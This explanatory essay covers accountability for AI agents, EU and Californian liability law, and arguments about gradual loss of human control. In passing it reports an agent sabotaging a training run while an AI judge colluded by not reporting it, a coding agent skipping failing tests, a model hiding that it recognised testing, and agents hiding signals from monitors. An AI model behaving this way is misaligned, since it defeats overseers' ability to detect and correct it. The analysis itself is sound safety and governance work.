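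Elish gives the example of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off a flow of water, the reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve stuck open. The operators had no direct reading of an important water level and had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. But the plant's managers had known about the clogged filters that started the trouble, and had told workers to save time and money when testing valves. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but it was unfair that so much of the blame stopped with them.

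In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and they criticised Uber's safety practices. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver wasn't blameless, but the job was to watch a machine that rarely needed help, which people are known to do badly.

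When users of AI agents approve dozens of commands an hour, a record of each approval makes it easy to name the person who let a harmful command through. The record proves that they clicked a button, but it is little evidence that they understood the command or had time to read it.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that companies and public bodies also use human reviewers to make weak systems look safe. They call this *humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing. They cite Ben Green, who warned in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". The rules assume that people can supervise the algorithm effectively, which often hasn't been tested.

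Wilson and colleagues support this with a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was largest in decision-making, and the combination tended to do better only when the people alone had been better judges than the AI. This is a demanding comparison, because a combination can do worse than the better partner and still improve on the other. Reviewers can also be useful when they have a clear display, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. But Wilson and colleagues are right that having a reviewer is not in itself evidence of safety.

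The law can also give organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer. EU data-protection rules give people special rights over important decisions based "solely on automated processing", so an organisation may try to avoid these rules by adding a person at the end of the process. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score. Anyone using this ruling would still need to show how much the bank's staff relied on the score.

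### Controls before the harm

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that AI agents now take consequential actions faster than institutions can assign responsibility or repair the damage. They say this happens because many people contribute to an agent's action, the agent acts too fast for anyone to intervene, and existing laws and ethical rules assume that people make decisions one after another.

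Some writers blame part of the confusion about who is responsible on the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a machine that can work without a prompt at each step, while philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can adopt its own moral principles. An agent can be autonomous in the engineers' sense without being able to bear responsibility. A company that says its agent "autonomously" deleted a database has left out who gave the agent permission to do so.

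Unlike Matthias, Medsker and Virmani generally think that responsible people exist, and that the difficulty is finding them and making them act. But they also describe such a failure as "everyone's and no one's", which comes close to accepting Matthias's claim. Their database example suggests a better answer, because whoever set the permissions could have withheld one.

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, is more concerned with what deters an agent before it acts. A scientist who considers hiding a faulty result knows that discovery could end their career, but an agent has no career to lose. Its owner can retrain it or switch it off afterwards, and a court can fine the owner, but neither gives the agent a personal reason to hold back. DeBardeleben calls this difference *accountability asymmetry*.

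Suppose a laboratory tells an AI agent to repair a physics simulation that keeps crashing. The agent could correct the physical error or loosen a numerical tolerance so that the program finishes with a wrong answer. DeBardeleben recommends governing such an agent like critical infrastructure. It would have only the permissions it needs and would test changes on a copy. A separate person or system would have to approve risky changes, and the laboratory would keep an unalterable record and a way to undo each change. An approver that shares the agent's aims would add little protection. In one simulated Anthropic experiment, an AI agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

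DeBardeleben accepts two objections in part. Societies already hold companies responsible for autopilots and medical devices without trying to punish the machines, and careful operators of large computers already use most of the proposed controls. The proposal is still useful because it makes the owner's responsibility take effect before the harm, when someone can still prevent it. Giving agents something to lose would be riskier, because an agent that feared being switched off might hide its mistakes. The paper is an argument with worked examples, so it doesn't measure how much harm the controls would prevent.

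### The law in December 2026

No single law settles who answers for an AI agent. The main rules come from different places and cover different stages, from designing a system to compensating a victim.

| Rule | What it does | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: oversight and records | Requires high-risk systems to keep logs and allow effective human supervision | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
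| EU AI Act: explanation | Lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions about them | Formally from 2 August 2026, but it depends on rules that start later |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software | To products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| California's AB 316 | Bars the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously | Since 1 January 2026 |
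| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Made an airline answer for its chatbot's false information | Decided in February 2024 |

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who supervise a *high-risk* system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice problems, interpret and override its output, and stop it. These requirements largely match the four conditions of oversight described earlier. Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation using the system, to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, so these rules would probably cover a risk model like the Dutch tax authority's.

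These duties don't apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates and explains that the EU postponed the duties partly because technical standards weren't ready. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also softened a duty on organisations, which previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI and now have to take measures to help them gain that knowledge.

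Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of a listed high-risk system when a decision based on its output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or basic rights. The deployer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not everything that happened inside the model. According to the law firm Steptoe, amendments to the Act leave unchanged any dates they don't specifically address, so this right seems to have applied since August. But the amendments postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it's unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

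The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) comes closer to answering Matthias's argument. A victim has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning, and the directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. The robot dog's maker therefore couldn't escape liability by pointing out that the dog had taught itself to gallop. Part of Matthias's argument still works as a defence, since manufacturers can usually avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

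The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise. The EU withdrew the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal on fault-based claims, so national law still governs most claims against users of AI.

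California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. This doesn't make them automatically liable, because they can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and whether someone else shares the fault.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a passenger named Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly said that Moffatt could claim the reduction after buying a ticket. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees, without needing to find out why the chatbot had made the mistake. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case was unusually easy to prove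 because Moffatt had a screenshot.

### A farm drains its neighbour's well

Suppose the farm described earlier, which grew from 100 to 140 hectares, is in the EU and has a permit to pump 500,000 cubic metres of groundwater a year. Its manager tells an AI agent to keep the crops healthy and the electricity bill low. The agent pumps 560,000. In August the water level falls below the pump in a neighbour's household well, and the pump burns out.

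| Party | What they could have known | What they may not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, who sells the agent | An agent told to save money might pump too much | This farm's permit or the state of this aquifer |
| Deployer, the farm company | The permit, the larger area and the meter reading | Why the agent ran the pumps on a given night |
| User, the farm's manager | The instruction and what the dashboard showed | Total pumping, if the dashboard showed only water per hectare |
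| Injured neighbour | When the well ran dry | That an agent was involved, or how much it pumped |

The farm company is the most obvious party to answer. It held the permit, chose to expand and put the agent in charge of the pumps. It exceeded its permit whether a person or a machine opened the valves. It might also owe the neighbour compensation, depending on national law, but "the agent did it" would be a poor defence, and in California AB 316 would rule it out. The manager could easily become the moral crumple zone, particularly if the dashboard showed a 20 percent saving and nobody had asked the manager to watch the meter.

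The developer's liability depends on what went wrong. If the company entered the permit limit and the agent didn't apply it, the agent was probably defective. If nobody entered the limit, the developer could argue that the software worked as described, and the neighbour might reply that a safe product would have prompted the company for one. The Product Liability Directive could cover the burnt-out household pump if the developer put the agent on the market after 9 December 2026. It wouldn't cover a pump that another farm used only for business. It might also exclude the cost of drilling a deeper well, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

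The AI Act would probably not help much, even after 2027. The amending regulation's preamble excludes systems intended solely for "performance optimisation" or "automation" from what counts as a safety function, and most irrigation software fits that description. The farm would then have no duty under the Act to keep the agent's logs. The neighbour couldn't rely on Article 86 either, because the farm's decision was about its crops, not the neighbour.

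To win, the neighbour would need several kinds of evidence:

- the farm's meter readings and permit, to show how much extra it pumped
- the agent's settings, instructions and logs, to show whether the company or the software was at fault
- water levels from several wells before and after the pumping
- rainfall records and other farms' withdrawals, to rule out other causes

The agent's log could help identify the fault, though it might not show which task an action belonged to and couldn't show what happened underground. The log might also be deleted before the aquifer responds, which may take years. Even for high-risk systems, the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is only six months.

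Suppose the water level fell by 4 metres, and the neighbour's pump failed when the fall reached 3.8. A hydrologist estimates that the farm's extra 60,000 cubic metres caused 0.3 metres of the fall, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. If it is 0.3, the level would have fallen by only 3.7 metres without the extra pumping, and the pump would have kept working. If it is 0.1, the level would have fallen by 3.9 metres and the pump would have failed anyway. The company clearly broke its permit, but the neighbour may still lose the case because of that 20-centimetre difference.

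Proof becomes harder still if fifty farms each pumped too much. Suppose the water fell by 4 metres, and the farms' excess pumping caused 3 of those, or 6 centimetres each. Any one farm could truthfully say that without its excess pumping, the level would still have fallen by 3.94 metres and the pump would still have failed. Yet without the excess pumping from all fifty, the level would have fallen by only 1 metre. Courts have ways of dealing with shared causes, but these differ between countries. If all fifty farms used the same faulty agent, its developer would be the easiest party to connect to the whole loss, and might be the only company with records from every farm.

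A meter that shut off the pumps at 500,000 cubic metres, and that the agent couldn't override, would have prevented the farm from breaching its permit without anyone having to understand the agent's decisions. The meter wouldn't protect the neighbour if the authority had issued permits for more water than the aquifer could supply. The well could then run dry even if every farm obeyed the law, and the neighbour would have to ask the authority, rather than any farm or software company, to explain its decision.

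## Whether lost understanding could lead to catastrophe

Some AI researchers think that people could end up understanding so little about delegated decisions that the result would be far worse than any failure described so far. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines a *catastrophic risk* as a risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. An *existential risk* is a catastrophic risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. In the scenarios discussed here, people gradually hand over control and find out too late that they can't get it back.

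### The argument in five steps

1. People and institutions hand more and more decisions to AI.
2. They judge the results by proxy measures, such as profit or reported crime.
3. They lose their independent means of checking whether those measures still reflect what they care about.
4. They come to depend on the systems so heavily that taking the decisions back would be very costly.
5. Errors build up unnoticed, or many systems fail at once, and people can't recover.

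The evidence gets thinner towards the end of the argument.

| Step | Empirical support so far |
|---|---|
| Decisions move to AI | Strong in software, weaker in electricity and water |
| Proxy measures | Strong, but people relied on them long before AI |
| Lost means of checking | Partial: mostly small or short studies of individuals |
| Costly reversal | Mostly historical comparisons |
| Errors that build up or strike together | Simulations and smaller failures, but no catastrophe |

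Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of American critical infrastructure, and that it is being adopted faster than safeguards are put in place. If so, the first step is already happening well beyond software. But the grid operators and water companies described earlier mostly use AI for advice or are still testing it, so the pace probably varies a lot between industries.

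This route leads to catastrophe only if all five steps happen. If each had an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 50 percent each, the chance would be about 3 percent. Nobody has measured these probabilities, but moderate doubt about each step means much greater doubt about the whole sequence. A low probability for this route wouldn't show that AI is safe, because AI could also cause a disaster in other ways, such as through deliberate misuse.

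### Getting what you measure

The best-known version of the argument is Part I of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whichever works. But they can't rely on trial and error to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects it to favour easily measured goals even more than companies and governments already do.

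Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. An AI system meant to reduce reported burglaries compares two policies. Better street lighting would prevent 100 burglaries and cut reports to 540. A longer report form would prevent none, but the system chooses it because it would discourage enough victims from reporting to cut reports to 500.

Donald Hobson, who gives a similar example in a comment on the essay, expects people to realise quickly what such a system is doing. They could if someone surveyed victims. In Christiano's scenario, people make corrections like this for a while. Eventually the systems become so complex that people need AI to make the corrections as well, and they judge that AI by another measure. Law enforcement ends up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints while its figures look excellent. There may never be a moment when everyone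 agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer for a time.

Christiano clarified in the comments that Part I isn't about machines that kill people. He thought developers could probably prevent that by building systems that do only what people would find acceptable on video. In Part I, the videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong, because the problem would lie in facts too complicated for people to grasp. He thought the most likely outcome was that people would avoid catastrophe by solving *intent alignment*, the problem of making AI try to do what people want. If they failed, he expected the gradual phase to last perhaps about a year before AI systems took over outright.

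In a later clarification that another commenter quotes, Christiano says he now thinks such a failure would become permanent mainly because misaligned AI systems would seek power. On this view, lost understanding would make people less able to notice and stop those systems, but it probably wouldn't cause a permanent catastrophe by itself.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need human work and thought to function, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and able to work. If most of its money came from taxes on AI profits, it would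 have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. Both shares could fall sharply if AI took over most paid work. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder result *relative disempowerment*. Suppose people spend 70 units in an economy of 100. The economy then grows to 1,000, mostly through AI-run companies trading with each other, and people spend 140. They are twice as rich, but their share of the economy has fallen from 70 to 14 percent, so companies have less reason to make what people want.

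In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet even basic needs. If bidding by AI companies tripled the price of land and energy, people whose income had doubled could afford only two-thirds as much land and energy as before.

In the milder result, people might live better than they do today but have almost no say over humanity's future. Opinions differ on how bad this would be, and whether it counts as a catastrophe depends on how much one values having that say.

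This is mostly a prediction. Workers' share of American income has stayed fairly stable for more than a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people could move into more complex work, whereas AI may eventually do that work too. It's also unclear how much governments' good behaviour depends on needing their citizens. Norway earns a lot from oil and still serves its people well, though it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

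The two scenarios call for different remedies, and better explanations of AI would do more to prevent Christiano's. In his scenario, developers fail to make AI do what people want, and people lose control largely because they can't tell what is going on. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, because companies that kept people in charge would lose out to those that didn't. Workers might understand why a company had replaced them and still be unable to stop it.

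### Why turning back could be hard

In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020), Sam Clarke gives five reasons why people might fail to reverse course. Companies and governments that gave up AI would fall behind their rivals, those who profited from it would lobby against change, and many people would honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. Clarke thinks these three pressures would mainly delay a correction, but that it could become impossible if society could no longer function without the AI systems or if the systems resisted.

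Clarke compares this to the spread of farming, which arguably made many people's lives worse. Societies kept farming because it produced more food, and later generations lost the skills to hunt and gather. This resembles Bainbridge's worry about industrial plant operators who never learn to run the plant by hand. Clarke also compares it to the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns, and trade with the British made Māori better off at first, but the British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war.

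These cases show how people can lose control through a series of choices that each made sense at the time. They don't show how often this happens, because Clarke chose them to illustrate the theory. Countries have given up useful technologies, such as leaded petrol, but they had a substitute for it. The substitute for an AI system may be people who know how to do its job, and there may not be enough of them left.

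### Would people notice and resist?

Critics of Christiano on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, think people generally try new tools on everything, notice where the results are absurd and stop using the tools there. For example, George Dantzig, a mathematician who invented a powerful optimisation method in the 1940s, once used it to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 stock cubes a day. After a few more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

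Dantzig noticed the mistake because he already knew what a reasonable dinner looked like. A government that asked AI to redesign its pension system might have no such knowledge, and might not see the results for 40 years. The diet example therefore gives good reason to expect people to catch errors in areas they still understand, but it doesn't answer the third step of the argument.

The critics also question why Christiano singles out measurement, since AI has other weaknesses, such as needing large amounts of data, and one could invent a disaster based on any of them. One answer is that better models may overcome the other weaknesses without learning what people really want. Tobias Baumann, another commenter, doubts this too, because a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano accepts that AI need not have this weakness. Today's agents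 understand requests in ordinary language, but some still meet the measured target without doing what the user wanted, like the coding agent that dealt with failing tests by having them skipped.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In real societies, people also resist by forming movements, governments make different choices, and trends can reverse. Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, which is why a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore cause great upheaval before such AI exists, which Jedlička calls a *social singularity*.

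Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion. Christiano expects reform movements to be poorly directed and countries that slow down to fall behind. These are assumptions about whether resistance would succeed, and Jedlička is right that nobody has shown them to be true. The Pew surveys described earlier found that most Americans want more control over how AI is used in their lives, which suggests there would be at least some resistance. The resulting upheaval could stop a harmful trend, but it could also lead rival governments to adopt AI faster.

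Noticing a problem may not be enough to fix it either. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* warns that when developers see a problem and train the AI until the problem no longer appears, they may only have made it harder to notice. Training on human approval is especially prone to this, because it rewards whatever people think is good. The essay also raises the counterargument that organisations have always given their staff reasons to hide problems, and humanity has survived. That is somewhat reassuring as long as outsiders can still find the problems, as journalists and members of parliament did in the Dutch benefits scandal.

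### How fast institutions change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also take AI's potential seriously, but they expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. A hospital that buys a better AI system still has to train staff, change procedures and satisfy regulators. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when the stakes are high, organisations are slow to adopt models they can't easily understand. This would work against the argument's first step, because the systems people understood least would be the last to take over important decisions.

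Slow adoption gives people time to find faults and keep their skills. But a catastrophe could also develop gradually, and people may find a slow loss of skill harder to notice than a sudden one. Adoption can also be fast. Anthropic made automated review the default for many users of its coding agent on a single day in August 2026, and none of those users had to reorganise anything. The argument that slow adoption protects people is stronger for hospitals and power grids than for software that updates itself.

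Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad set of defences. They call resilience, the ability to absorb a failure and recover from it, the most neglected. For example, a water company could keep enough trained staff to run its pumps by hand for a week and test this once a year. It wouldn't need to know how its AI would fail, so this protection is particularly useful when nobody fully understands the system. However, the company would have to pay for skills it rarely uses.

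### Could AI explain AI?

People may not need to understand AI unaided. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested in a comment on Christiano's essay that people could use increasingly capable AI to improve their own reasoning. People can also check many answers they couldn't have found themselves. An auditor might never spot one false invoice among a million, but can easily confirm it is false once an AI points it out.

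Shah also argued, in reply to Clarke, that machine-learning systems are easier to interpret than people, since researchers can examine the systems' internal workings. A commenter called Ofer disagreed, arguing that a newspaper editor can explain why a story is on the front page, and colleagues can confirm or dispute the explanation, whereas it's much harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a particular post. Both have a point, since researchers can inspect every number inside a model, but this is useful only if someone can work out what the numbers mean.

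Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to translate those numbers into words. As a language model works, it represents information as long lists of numbers called *activations*. The method uses two copies of the model:

activation h → description in words → reconstructed activation ĥ

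The first copy writes a description of h. The second sees only this description and uses it to produce ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible, so the description has to retain much of the information in h. The researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested without mentioning it in its own text.

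However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true or readable explanations, so a description could help the second copy reconstruct h and still mislead a person. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they confirmed their case studies by other methods. But an investigator who must confirm each explanation by another method can't yet rely on the explanations alone.

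Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work to safety research that could be useful within 18 months. A full explanation has proved difficult. Translating models' internal activity into text looks more promising, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

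Tools for reading activations are also becoming more necessary. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. People who supervise AI by reading what it writes may therefore miss more as models improve, unless these tools improve faster.

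Even a perfect translation of an agent's reasons wouldn't show the consequences of its actions. It also wouldn't help much against gradual disempowerment, in which the AI may be doing exactly what its owner wants.

### Would many systems fail together?

An organisation can use several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. If three safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, all three fail together only 0.1 percent of the time (0.1³). If each still fails 10 percent of the time but half of those failures come from a weakness they all share, all three fail together about 5 percent of the time, or 50 times as often. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask which of these cases better describes current methods for making AI safe. They note that every method may fail under some conditions, so the risk depends heavily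 on whether different methods fail under the same ones.

In the simulated Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, an AI judge declined to report another agent's sabotage, so the safeguard failed together with the system it was checking. This gives the argument's fifth step some support, but one simulated case isn't enough to estimate how often such failures would happen.

Bad behaviour might also spread from one agent to another, depending on how many agents see each other's work. As a rough calculation, suppose each agent that sees a teammate cheat has a 40 percent chance of copying it. If two new agents see each cheat, it leads to 0.8 further cheats on average, and the behaviour eventually dies out. If three see it, it leads to 1.2, and the behaviour spreads. A company could therefore slow the spread by limiting which agents see each other's work, but the agents would then have fewer chances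 to catch each other's honest mistakes.

The 40 percent figure is invented. The real one could be much lower, particularly between companies that use different agents for different jobs. Even if cheating did spread, it wouldn't necessarily do catastrophic harm.

Supervisors would find it harder to stop such a spread if they couldn't follow what agents told each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists two dangers: agents' messages may gradually become unintelligible to people, and agents may hide signals inside messages that look ordinary. If all the agents belong to one organisation, it can change or stop any of them. If they belong to several, each would need the others' cooperation to do this, and on the open internet there may be nobody with authority over the whole group.

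In the discussion of Clarke's essay, Shah thought AI systems were unlikely to communicate unintelligibly, because developers would train them to use ordinary language. Ofer replied that companies would want systems that maximised profit or users' time, whether or not people could follow them. Developers have mostly done what Shah expected, and today's agents usually write to each other in ordinary language. But models are increasingly able to reason without writing anything down, so the agents' readable messages may reveal less about what they are doing.

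Many systems can fail together without causing a permanent disaster. Christiano's Part II describes a chain of automation failures from which people can't recover, but Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that it doesn't explain what would make recovery impossible. In the Iberian blackout, thousands of devices disconnected within seconds, yet engineers restored power within a day because they still had working equipment and knew how to restart the grid. A failure would be much more dangerous if the people or machines needed for recovery depended on the same AI that failed.

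### What would change the odds

Some of the following observations would require new studies, but organisations could make others with a simple test.

| Question | Catastrophe more likely | Catastrophe less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Do people keep their skills? | Staff trained with AI can't do the job or find its mistakes without it | They do as well as staff trained without it |
| Do the measures still work? | Dashboards improve while independent surveys show more harm | Surveys and outside audits agree with the dashboards |
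| Can people turn back? | Essential services fail when they practise working without AI | They run safely without it, even if more slowly |
| Can people explain the systems? | Tools miss faults that researchers have planted in new models | Tools find planted faults as reliably in new models as in old ones |
| Do failures spread? | The same fault appears in agents from several companies at once | Faults stay within one system and people trace them quickly |
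| Do institutions still respond to people? | Governments ignore widespread complaints about AI without losing support | Voters, courts or customers force them to change course |

A fall in the number of reported AI failures could mean that systems had become safer or that people had become worse at noticing failures. Planting known faults would help to distinguish the two. If reports fell while people still found most of the planted faults, the systems had probably improved. If people found fewer planted faults than before, that would be a warning that they were also missing more of the real failures.
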